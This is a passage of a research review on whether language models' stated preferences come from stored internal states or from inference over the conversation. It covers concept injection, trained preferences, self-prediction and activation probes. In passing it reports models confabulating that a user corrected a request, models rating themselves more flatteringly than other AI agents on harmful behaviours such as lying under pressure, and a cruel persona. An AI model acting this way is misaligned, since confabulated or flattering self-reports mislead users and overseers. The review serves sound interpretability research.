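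The researchers also tested whether the cache preserved the identity of the injected concept. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and measured how much information its choice of number gave about the injected concept. Perfect identification would give 3.17 bits. The model reached 0.61 bits with the plain explanation and 1.05 with the added document. Its best result was 1.66 bits, under a poetic prompt with a text about human introspection. Under that prompt, at a layer near the end of the model, it identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

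The signal was often stronger in these late layers than in the final output, so a model that denies detecting a change may still contain information about it. The effect of the prompt is also hard to predict. The document about introspection helped Qwen but reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent.

Text that the model wrote during an injection remains after the injection is removed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues solved this problem by fixing the first reply. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes another solution for when the model completes a task before the experimenter asks about its state. One version of the later question omits the task and the model's answer, which separates the effect of the delay from the effect of the model rereading its own words.

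### What the model detects

Most of the dispute concerns a simpler experiment in which Lindsey told the model that a concept might be injected and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

Injections might make models more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this with 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used controls closer to the original question. They asked the open model Qwen3-235B whether another model had received an injection, whether it felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

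At many layers, the model said yes about another model as often as about itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on layers where this bias was smaller. Even in one of their chosen settings, the model said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and it said yes to the question about the cow 16.3 per cent of the time. It said yes more often to the question about its own injected thoughts, so the bias explains some of the effect but probably not all of it. A preference study needs controls this similar to its main question, because questions about penguins would not have revealed this bias.

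Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested the bias in another way. If detection depended on a single direction in the activations that favours "yes", reversing a vector that triggers detection should favour "no". They took pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B detected relatively often, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected both the difference and its negative. Both triggered detection in 23.3 per cent of pairs, which a single yes-direction can't explain.

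They also found that Gemma's refusal training hid some of its ability. Suppressing the refusal mechanism raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A low detection rate may thus reflect a tendency to avoid claims about internal states as well as a lack of access to them.

The model may also be detecting only that something is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often called this an injected thought. When given separate options for a manipulated prompt and manipulated activations, neither model could reliably tell the two apart.

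Singh and colleagues accept that injection experiments rule out that the model bases its answer only on the input. They object to the further claim that the model monitors its own states. They compare it with a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold. The program's report depends on its internal state, but the program doesn't have to represent that state as its own.

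The weaker finding still helps separate stored preferences from self-inference, because it shows that a report can depend on something other than the transcript. But a report of which of two holidays the model prefers has to depend on the content of the internal state, not just on whether the state is unusual.

Lederman and Mahowald found little evidence that detecting an injected concept gives models access to what the concept is. Across 821 injected concepts, 74.8 per cent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Apple was also the most common wrong guess for Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3 per cent. The models seemed to detect a disturbance and guess an ordinary word. If they had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "boat" for "ocean".

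The injection may have produced the correct guesses by making the model more likely to say the word. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, Qwen detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, at least for injections in the middle and later layers. Correct guesses also tended to appear later in its replies than wrong ones, possibly because the continuing injection took time to overcome the model's tendency to say "apple".

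They argue that the results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues are inconclusive. The cache clearly preserved information about which concept the researchers had injected, but that information could influence the model's choice from a list even if the model didn't recognise where the information came from. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

The prefill experiment is harder to explain as generic anomaly detection, because a matching vector had a different effect from an unrelated one. The mechanism could still be simple. Lindsey suggests that part of the model may compare the word in the reply with the word its earlier state predicted, and signal whether they match. This would let the model check an answer against its intention without being able to describe the intention.

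The findings also vary between replications. *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b*, an online post, reports no effect in that model when success required both detecting an injection and naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald found that the same model detected injections in 31.7 per cent of coherent replies at its best layer and named the concept in 12.9 per cent. The post describes a problem called causal bypassing, in which a change produces an accurate report without acting through the state the report describes. For instance, an injection meant to make a model prefer mountains might only make it more likely to write "mountains".

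### Reports that follow an internal state and are false

A report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong. In Lindsey's experiment, altering the model's internal state sometimes made it claim that it had meant to say "bread", but Lindsey had chosen the word.

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, found a much stronger effect. Ou asked six open models for a haiku on one topic while changing their internal state to represent another. When asked to quote the request word for word, the models named the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic, even though the true request was still in the conversation. Among the four models whose answers were easy to score, 95 of 96 haikus were about the injected topic.

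When reminded of the true topic, the models dropped the injected topic and wrote only about the real one in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. One model, asked about a quark but influenced toward antibiotics, reasoned that the user had first said quark and then corrected the request, though the user had made no correction. In a closer look at that model, 29 per cent of its reasoning after a warning contained a similar story about the user, and the rest simply asserted the injected topic.

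This resembles choice blindness in people, but here the misleading information was in the model's internal state and the correct record was in the transcript. Wu's models usually used such a record to correct the user. Ou's results suggest that a model may fail to do so when the change affects its internal representation of the request. But the injections were artificial, so we can't infer from them how often this happens in ordinary use.

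A self-report can change with a model's internal state and still be false, so researchers need a separate measure of whether it is true. For a preference, that measure is the model's baseline, meaning what it usually chooses without an injection. If a model usually chooses beaches but says after an injection that it has always preferred mountains, the statement reflects its current state but misdescribes its stored preference.

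### From an intended answer to a lasting preference

These methods could measure how much a choice depends on the transcript and how much on an earlier internal state. Suppose a model chooses mountains and beaches equally often in fresh conversations. The experimenter injects one of the two concepts while the model reads the question, then plants a reply that names either option. The experimenter then removes the injection and later asks for the choice again. The table gives invented results for how often the model chooses mountains, with log-odds in brackets.

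| Planted reply | Mountains injected before the reply | Beaches injected before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Mountains" | 83% (1.6) | 60% (0.4) |
| "Beaches" | 40% (−0.4) | 17% (−1.6) |

Changing the reply moves the log-odds by 2.0, and changing the earlier state moves them by 1.2. If the model relied only on the visible text, the two columns would be the same. The experimenter should also inject unrelated concepts, inject the same concepts after the reply, and ask which holiday a stranger would choose. If the injection affects the answer about the stranger just as much, it is probably making one word more likely in general, in which case the experiment gives no evidence about the model's own choice.

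Even a clear result would apply only to a state that the experimenter created within one conversation. The answer a model intends to give can reflect a stored preference, as when it settles on "octopus" while reading a question about animals, but it can also come from the question's wording, earlier text or an injection. Injecting "bread" makes the model temporarily treat "bread" as its intended word, but does not give it a liking for bread that would carry over to the next conversation.

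Lindsey leaves open whether models can introspect on representations of preferences, and Lederman and Mahowald caution that self-knowledge of preferences may work through other mechanisms. Steering a model along a direction linked to preference addresses the question more directly, but that change also disappears when the steering stops. A lasting preference has to be in the weights. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) instilled such preferences by training models on decisions, and found that the models could come to report these preferences without any training in how to report them.

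## Training in a known preference and asking for it in a new conversation

When a model says that it prefers low ceilings, there is usually no independent way to check whether this is true. Fresh conversations show what it tends to choose, but the choice and the statement may both come from the same idea about what people like. An experimenter who trains a preference into the model knows the correct answer. If the preference is chosen at random, the model can't guess it from what people like, and if the experimenter asks about it in a new conversation, the model has no earlier turns to infer it from.

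### The random-weights experiment

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained preferences into OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on new examples. The examples described 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, one per attribute. The character then chose the option with the higher score:

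score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here w is an attribute's weight and a is the option's value on that attribute, converted to a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and two condos are otherwise identical. The condo with values 0.9 and 0.5 scores 72 − 20 = 52, and the one with 0.3 and 0.1 scores 24 − 4 = 20, so Macbeth chooses the first. The models were shown 50 choices for each character, 5,000 in all, but never the weights.

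To check what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each character, with each choice in a separate context, and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. These learned weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers then asked each model to imagine making a choice as the character and to report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They asked ten times per character, again in separate contexts, and averaged the answers. The table shows the correlation between the reports and the learned weights.

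| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' near-zero correlations show that common sense was little help in guessing the weights. The later reports can't be inferences from the conversation, because the models never reported weights in a context where they had also made a choice. The questions also gave no hint of the right answer, which rules out compliance.

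Models could reach a correlation of about 0.5 without knowing the weights precisely. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a report that gave only the correct direction for each attribute, such as 50 for everything Macbeth wants more of and −50 for everything else, would correlate with them at 0.87. A report that got the direction right 81 per cent of the time would still reach 0.54. However, the researchers estimated each character's learned weights from only 50 choices, and noise in those estimates would lower the correlation even for a perfect report.

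To train the models in self-report, Plunkett and colleagues showed them the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also raised the correlation for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained in, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The starting correlations are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem, because a model can use the same common sense to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean and to describe what he would want.

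All of these preferences belonged to characters, so the reports show what the models had learned about choosing as someone like Macbeth, not what the assistant prefers when it speaks as itself. An earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues, which Lindsey describes, comes closer to testing the assistant's own preferences. They fine-tuned models to make risky decisions, and the models then described their own attitude to lotteries as "risk-seeking". But a broad tendency like this is easier to report than five random weights. A future study could combine the two methods by training random weights into choices that the assistant makes for itself.

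### Whether the report comes from the preference

Training a model on choices may change how it chooses condos for Macbeth and may also separately store the fact that Macbeth likes high ceilings. The model could then report that fact without using the preference that guides its choices. Plunkett and colleagues accept that fine-tuning may have had this side effect. Singh and colleagues, who are sceptical of other evidence for introspection, credit the experiment with strong controls but note the same ambiguity.

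Under either explanation, the report comes from the weights, not the conversation. But if the model stored a separate description of its preference, it may have inferred that description from the 5,000 choices during training, by something like Bem's process. The description could become inaccurate if the preference later changed.

Training often changes a model's self-descriptions and its dispositions together. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, fine-tuned ten open models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions came from one belief about the self, such as being incapable. Although the training replies rarely named the belief, the models became 19 to 32 percentage points more likely to choose general statements of it, depending on the model. Their behaviour changed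 too. Models trained on "incapable" reactions chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as those trained on "capable" ones, on factual questions that both versions answered correctly when they had to answer.

A model's description of itself can also influence its preferences. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on descriptions of themselves that contained no preferences or goals, and the models' stated preferences about being modified or replicated changed. It did not test whether the models would act on those preferences. Still, a match between a model's self-description and its preferences does not show which produced the other.

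Very small changes to a model can produce both a preference and the ability to report it. Lindsey reports that another team made a model risk-seeking by training only a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to its activations, and the model could still report the tendency. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* says more cautiously that models "sometimes" keep this ability under such limited training. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a steering vector or a very small add-on to the weights came close to reproducing the effect. One vector has little room for a preference and a separate description of it, which suggests that the preference and the report share a cause. However, the vector may simply make everything related to risk more likely, including risky choices and the word "risk".

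A better way to distinguish these possibilities is to change the model's behaviour and see whether its report changes too. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. The training labels described how the original model behaved, and although a penalty discouraged the model from departing from that behaviour, it still drifted somewhat. Where its old and new behaviour called for different explanations, it described the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time, even though the labels described the old. The figure was 82 per cent for moral judgments and 63 per cent for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than the current model's.

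The researchers also copied internal activations between pairs of questions. When a copy changed the answer, it tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. A fixed description stored during training would not explain these results. The results concern sensitivity to hints rather than preferences, though, and the models had extensive practice in explaining themselves. The experiment shows that a model can learn to base its reports on its current behaviour, but Plunkett's models may have produced their first reports in another way.

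*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that acquire harmful behaviour in one round of training and lose it in another. The models' self-descriptions shifted with the second round. A preference study could train a model to reverse some of its trained choices and ask it to report its preferences at several points during the new training. If the choices reversed well before the reports did, the model would probably have stored a description of its preferences separate from the preferences themselves. If both changed together, the result would be harder to interpret, because the new examples could also have rewritten a separate description.

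The random-weights experiment allows a check that needs no further training, because the weights a model learns differ somewhat from the random weights in its training data. A description inferred from the training data should fit the random weights better, while a report based on the preference itself should fit the learned weights better, including their errors. The experimenter would have to allow for common-sense preferences, since a model that still somewhat favored large condos might show this in both its choices and its reports. Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the random weights partly to avoid rewarding them for describing such leftover preferences.

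### Whether an outside observer does as well

Bem asked whether observers could match people's reports of their own attitudes. Researchers have adapted this question to language models by training a second model on the first model's behaviour and comparing how well each predicts what the first model will do. If the first model predicts better, it must be using something that the second model did not get from the behavioural data.

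Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about answers they had not yet given. A question might give the model a list of animals and ask for the second letter of the word it would add, or ask whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers trained each model on up to 30,000 facts about its own behaviour, trained another model on the same facts, and tested both on new kinds of task. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for GPT-4o predicting Llama. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama predicting GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. Nor did more data help much, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after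 about 10,000 examples.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o predicted the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, though this fine-tuning included no questions about the model itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then report a property of it. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the main character in a story. A stored preference could also determine a report this way, since the model would be running the same process that makes the choice. But the advantage disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would give in to hints or to a user asking "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time,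 and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5 per cent of the time.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations instead of predictions. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how the first model would answer a similar question, with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers measured the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed. For example, raising accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent would remove a third of the errors. Across 18 models, the share ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

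A plausible explanation might help no matter which model wrote it, so the researchers replaced some explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on this measure. Unlike Binder's observers, the other models had not been trained on the original model's behaviour, and such training might have closed this small gap.

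Explanations also helped least, by 6 per cent, on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, the task closest to preferences. In one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men with the four women in the other lane, it swerved into the men.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They collected unexpected behaviour from realistic conversations and tested which changes to the prompt affected it. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects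 of such changes, using 23,944 examples about the model itself and, separately, 23,944 about the other model. For both targets, the other model predicted the effects as well as the target did.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why Belinda Li and colleagues found an advantage with the same two models in a test involving hints. The advantage may be fragile, or a more varied task may need more training data before it appears. The successful predictions in *Looking Inward* also differ in that they mostly concerned answers of a word or a letter, while an edit can affect a long reply in many ways. The null result doesn't rule out a small advantage, because each comparison used only about 1,400 or 1,500 test questions. A choice between two holidays is more like the short tasks in *Looking Inward*, but that paper's result may not carry over.

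When the preference is trained in, the observer model's training data needs careful choice. If the observer learns from the same 5,000 examples in the same form, it acquires the preference too. If it learns from them as a record of Macbeth's choices, it could in principle work out the weights, as a simple regression certainly could. The observer would then do well even if the first model were reading its own preference perfectly. The observer should instead learn from choices the first model made after training, and comparing the two models is more informative for choices where the first model departs from its training data.

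### Descriptions that fit any assistant

Even an accurate self-description may contain nothing specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things such as lie under pressure or abandon a correct answer when a user objected. In nine sets of tests, the researchers measured how well the predictions tracked differences between situations, such as whether a model gave in more often on law questions than on physics questions.

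When the researchers gave the models only a description of the situations, the models' predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would give in 0 per cent of the time in every subject. When the researchers showed the models the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, but it was 0.28 when they asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35 with a model's behaviour, though averaging also removes noise. A fairer comparison uses individual models' answers, which had a correlation of 0.27 with the same model's behaviour and 0.25 with that of the other models.

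The models behaved differently from one another, so accurate self-reports would have differed too. On some tests of how agents follow policies, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that nearly all of the measurable variation was specific to the model. Asking about "you" changed the answers, mainly by making them more flattering. On tests where a high rate was harmful, the models' estimates of their own rates were 0.15 lower than their estimates for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1.

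A model could answer an ordinary preference question by predicting what a typical AI assistant would say. Schwitzgebel's four models, for example, nearly all named the octopus as their favourite animal, so each could predict its own choice this way. A preference study should therefore also ask what a typical assistant would choose, and compare each model's report with other models' choices. Training in random preference weights avoids the problem, because general knowledge about assistants doesn't reveal how much weight one choosing on Macbeth's behalf would give to ceilings.

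Models can report random preference weights moderately well but know little about their own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the process producing a single answer contains that answer, whereas a rate across many situations exists only in how the model behaves overall. A weight on ceiling height is also a general tendency, but it may be easier to report because it affects each choice of condo.

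They also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they used to act. Experiments that train a model to report its preferences therefore need to measure its choices again after training.

### A trained preference against a planted history

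None of these experiments puts the trained preference in conflict with the conversation. The most direct test would train in a random preference, add earlier turns that contradict it, and check whether the model's report and next choice follow the preference or the conversation. No published study appears to have done this. Wu and colleagues came close by showing that their models kept the trained belief in other roles, but the researchers note that they did not test long conversations or contrary evidence.

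Studies of factual knowledge have run a similar test by giving models a document that contradicts what they learned in training. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), the models mostly adopted the document's answer on all but one set of questions. Models that pointed out the conflict were more likely to keep their trained answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that, when the trained answer was also present in the conversation, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a fact's popularity lowered the odds of following the document by 31 to 40 per cent. Strong trained preferences might likewise resist a planted history. But a document can contain better information about a fact than the model has, whereas an earlier turn is not a better source on what the model was trained to prefer.

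The experimenter could draw random weights for each of 100 kinds of everyday choice, as Plunkett and colleagues did. The training examples should have the assistant choose for itself instead of for a character such as Macbeth. A second copy of the model would learn the same weights with every sign reversed, so that one copy prefers high ceilings and the other low ones. The experimenter would then check both copies' choices in new conversations.

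Next, both copies of the model receive the same two versions of a conversation in which the assistant has already chosen several condos. The choices favour high ceilings in one version and low ceilings in the other. The turns contain no reasons for the choices, and the final options are new. The user asks for a choice in one run and for the weight that the model gives to ceiling height in a separate run, because asking for both in the same conversation would let the model infer its report from its latest choice. The table gives invented results, with log-odds in brackets.

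| Trained preference | Planted history | Chooses the higher ceiling | Average reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ceilings | High ceilings | 92% (2.5) | 70 |
| High ceilings | None | 82% (1.5) | 30 |
| High ceilings | Low ceilings | 62% (0.5) | −10 |
| Low ceilings | High ceilings | 38% (−0.5) | 10 |
| Low ceilings | None | 18% (−1.5) | −30 |
| Low ceilings | Low ceilings | 8% (−2.5) | −70 |

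Reversing the training changes the log-odds of the choice by 3.0, and reversing the history changes them by 2.0. Reversing the training changes the reported weight by 60 points, and reversing the history changes it by 80. When the two conflict, the model usually chooses according to its training but describes itself according to its history. Researchers who asked only for a report would conclude that the history had overwritten the preference, and those who recorded only choices would miss the change in the report.

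The conversation history could still be influencing the model's answers through a general context effect or a habit of staying consistent. The experiment therefore also needs conversations in which the user says that another model made the earlier choices or that a coin toss decided them.

Fine-tuning could bias the test toward the trained preference, because a model trained only on single questions with no earlier turns may learn to ignore conversation history. Some training examples should therefore follow unrelated conversation. A third copy of the model, trained on random choices, would show how much the history affects the answers of a model that has had the same amount of training but no consistent preference to learn.

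The weights should also vary in size, so that the experimenter can apply the slope test to preferences of known strength. The analysis should cluster standard errors by kind of choice. The experimenter should repeat the whole experiment with new random weights, because a single pair of fine-tuned models could differ by chance in how much they rely on their earlier turns.

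## Comparing stated preferences with probes of internal activations

Researchers can also use an open model's activations to check its reports of preferences that nobody deliberately trained into it. They use the model's choices to estimate how much it values each option, then train a probe to predict those values from its activations.

### From choices to a probe

*Utility Engineering* treats the value of an option, called its utility, as varying from one occasion to the next around a mean μ with a variance σ². The model picks whichever option has the higher utility on that occasion, so the probability that it chooses x over y is

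P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose every task has a variance of 0.5, which makes the denominator 1. A model chooses writing a poem over fixing code 73 per cent of the time, and fixing code over filling in a form 84 per cent of the time. The poem's mean utility is then about 0.6 above that of the code, which is about 1.0 above that of the form. These utilities predict that the model will choose the poem over the form 95 per cent of the time. If it does so only 60 per cent of the time, a single ranking describes its choices badly.

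A linear probe estimates the mean utility of a task from the activations the task produces:

estimated μ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here each x is an activation, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Only differences between utilities matter, so we can set the form's utility at −0.6, the code's at 0.4 and the poem's at 1.0. If a model has two activations and its probe has weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and a constant of zero, a new task with activations of 1.6 and 0.5 gets an estimated utility of 0.7. This is 1.3 above the form's utility, so the probe predicts that the model will choose the new task over the form 90 per cent of the time.

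In February 2025, *Utility Engineering* reported probes of this kind for 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. The probes' accuracy rose with the size of the model and approached that of utilities fitted directly to the choices. But accuracy alone does not show that a model represents how much it values an outcome. If a model avoids harmful outcomes, a probe that only detects descriptions of harm will predict many of its choices.

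### A probe for choices between tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real chat requests, maths problems and harmful requests. They trained the probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to decide how strongly to penalise large weights, and kept 1,000 for testing. Without the penalty, the probe could fit the utilities of all 4,000 training tasks perfectly by fitting noise, because each layer of Gemma has 5,376 activations per token.

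On the test tasks, the probe's estimates correlated at 0.87 with Gemma's utilities and 0.94 with Qwen's. When the researchers left a topic out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. They also trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents the content of a text as numbers. This baseline was less accurate for both models, especially on new topics, so the activations contained information about the models' choices that the encoder's output did not.

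The probe's readings also changed when the models' preferences changed. After instructions such as "you adore cheese", changes in the readings for tasks about cheese correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. The correlation was 0.88 when the instructions gave the model tastes that conflicted on a task, such as a maths problem about cheese for a model that loved cheese but found maths tedious. The instructions did not say which taste should take priority, so the probe could not have predicted the choice just by detecting that the model had been told to like something.

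Gilg and colleagues then tested whether the probe's direction in the activations affects choices. They added it to the activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across 150 pairs, Gemma chose a given task in about 1 per cent of replies when they subtracted the direction from that task's activations and in 99 per cent when they added it. A random direction had no effect. The researchers chose the range of strengths partly after seeing these results, but the effect is too large for that to explain it.

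The same method changed Qwen's choices by only 6 percentage points in a pilot with ten pairs, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities more accurately than Gemma's. Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98 to 99 per cent of its choices unchanged. Gemma can therefore choose without this signal, and its choices could change while the probe's reading stays the same.

### When context selects the preference

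Gilg and colleagues also told Gemma that it was Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless versions, inserted replies that carried out each request, and read the probe at the end of each reply. On average, the reading was 4.52 points lower for the harmful version than for the harmless one when Gemma was the ordinary assistant, and 1.15 points higher when it was Kross.

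The text-encoder baseline moved in the same direction, from −3.23 to −1.01, but did not change sign. The wording of the persona may therefore explain part of the shift. The reversal appeared only in Gemma at the end of the planted reply. In Qwen, and in Gemma at the end of the user's message, the gap only shrank.

The Kross persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the ordinary assistant's. If the assistant's probe detected only what the assistant would like, its predictions should have had a similar correlation with Kross's utilities, but the correlation was 0.24. The two personas therefore seem to share part of a representation, although the probe explains only about 6 per cent of the variation in Kross's utilities.

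During training, Gemma learned what cruel characters want, but the user's message determines whether that knowledge guides its choices. The weights contain several sets of preferences, and the context determines which one Gemma uses. Gemma did not have to infer Kross's tastes from its own earlier turns, because the user had described him before Gemma generated any text. This result is therefore not a clear case of either stored preference or self-inference.

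A planted turn might select preferences in the same way. After a message in which the assistant praises blockbuster games, the model may continue as a character with mainstream tastes. This is close to self-inference, since the earlier turn is evidence about which character is speaking. To test for selection, an experimenter could ask about music, restaurants and holidays after the planted turn, then compare the answers with those of a model told outright that it has mainstream tastes. If the planted turn and the explicit description change answers across these topics in the same way, the planted turn has probably done more than make one option more likely.

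Selection can also make the slope test misleading. If the correlation between the old and new utilities were −0.15, the slope would be close to zero, just as it would be if the conversation had overwritten the assistant's preferences. But those preferences are still in the weights and return when the experimenter removes the persona. In the sum used earlier, the context has changed S, the term for stored preferences, instead of adding to it.

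### Stated principles and actual choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. Researchers use these terms inconsistently for language models. *Utility Engineering* calls models' forced choices between outcomes stated preferences, while Gilg and colleagues call choices between tasks revealed preferences.

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the general principles that models stated with their choices in specific situations. GPT-4.1 said that it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It also chose to have a driverless car swerve into one pedestrian to save five people, but not into two pedestrians. The researchers asked 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and several specific versions of each. On average, the probability that the model followed a given principle differed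 between the general and specific questions by 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to most of the general questions.

Some of this difference is probably chance. Two sets of ten answers from a model that always answers at random would differ by about 0.18 on average. Some questions also did not match their specific versions. One asked whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, but its specific version asked which of two women the model liked when playing a man called Peter. A model's choice in that role can differ from what it believes most people would choose.

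Even a genuine gap does not show that the model inferred its stated principle from the conversation. The model answered the general and specific questions in separate conversations, so it had no earlier choice from which to infer a principle. Training could have produced one disposition for general questions and another for specific cases. To test for self-inference, the experimenter could have the model choose in a specific case, then ask for its general principle in the same conversation. Self-inference becomes more plausible if the stated principle moves toward the choice, and moves less when the user says that another model made that choice.

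The gap also depends on which answers the researcher allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways for each of 24 models, once from abstract comparisons between values and once from 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the abstract comparisons, and the researchers counted only its decisive answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

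When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because those models made too few decisive choices for a reliable ranking. With only 16 values to rank, the correlation is imprecise in any case. A correlation of 0.2 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.6.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt before the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the model's choices closer to its ranking, and it made the match worse for the Claude models. A model therefore does not always follow a description of its values in its context, although a ranking of 16 values may be hard to apply to a dilemma.

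### Reading the probe before and after a planted turn

A probe can help show whether a planted turn changes only what a model says or also how it evaluates the options. The experimenter first trains the probe on the model's choices in fresh conversations, using tasks that will not appear in the test, and then uses a fresh conversation to record the probe's reading for each test option, the model's stated preference, and the task it chooses to carry out.

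Next, the experimenter inserts a turn that contradicts the model's usual preference, presents the same options and repeats the probe reading before the model answers. The experimenter then asks the model to state its preference in one copy of the conversation and to choose an option in another.

| Stated preference | Probe reading | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Stays | The report has become detached from the preference | Does the choice of task also stay the same? |
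| Moves | Moves | The context has changed the evaluation itself | Does the same text have this effect in a user message? |
| Stays | Stays | The preference survived, or the planted turn was too weak | Does the turn shift weak preferences? |
| Stays | Moves | The statement is a fixed response, or the probe is reading the topic | Does the text-encoder baseline move too? |

If only the stated preference changes and the probe reading does not, the cause could be compliance, or the model could be inferring a preference from the conversation in a way that affects its report but not its choice. If both change, the model may have inferred a new preference, or the text may have changed its evaluation regardless of who wrote it. The probe shows whether the effect extends beyond the model's statement, but the experimenter still has to vary the turn's author and the user's reaction to find the cause.

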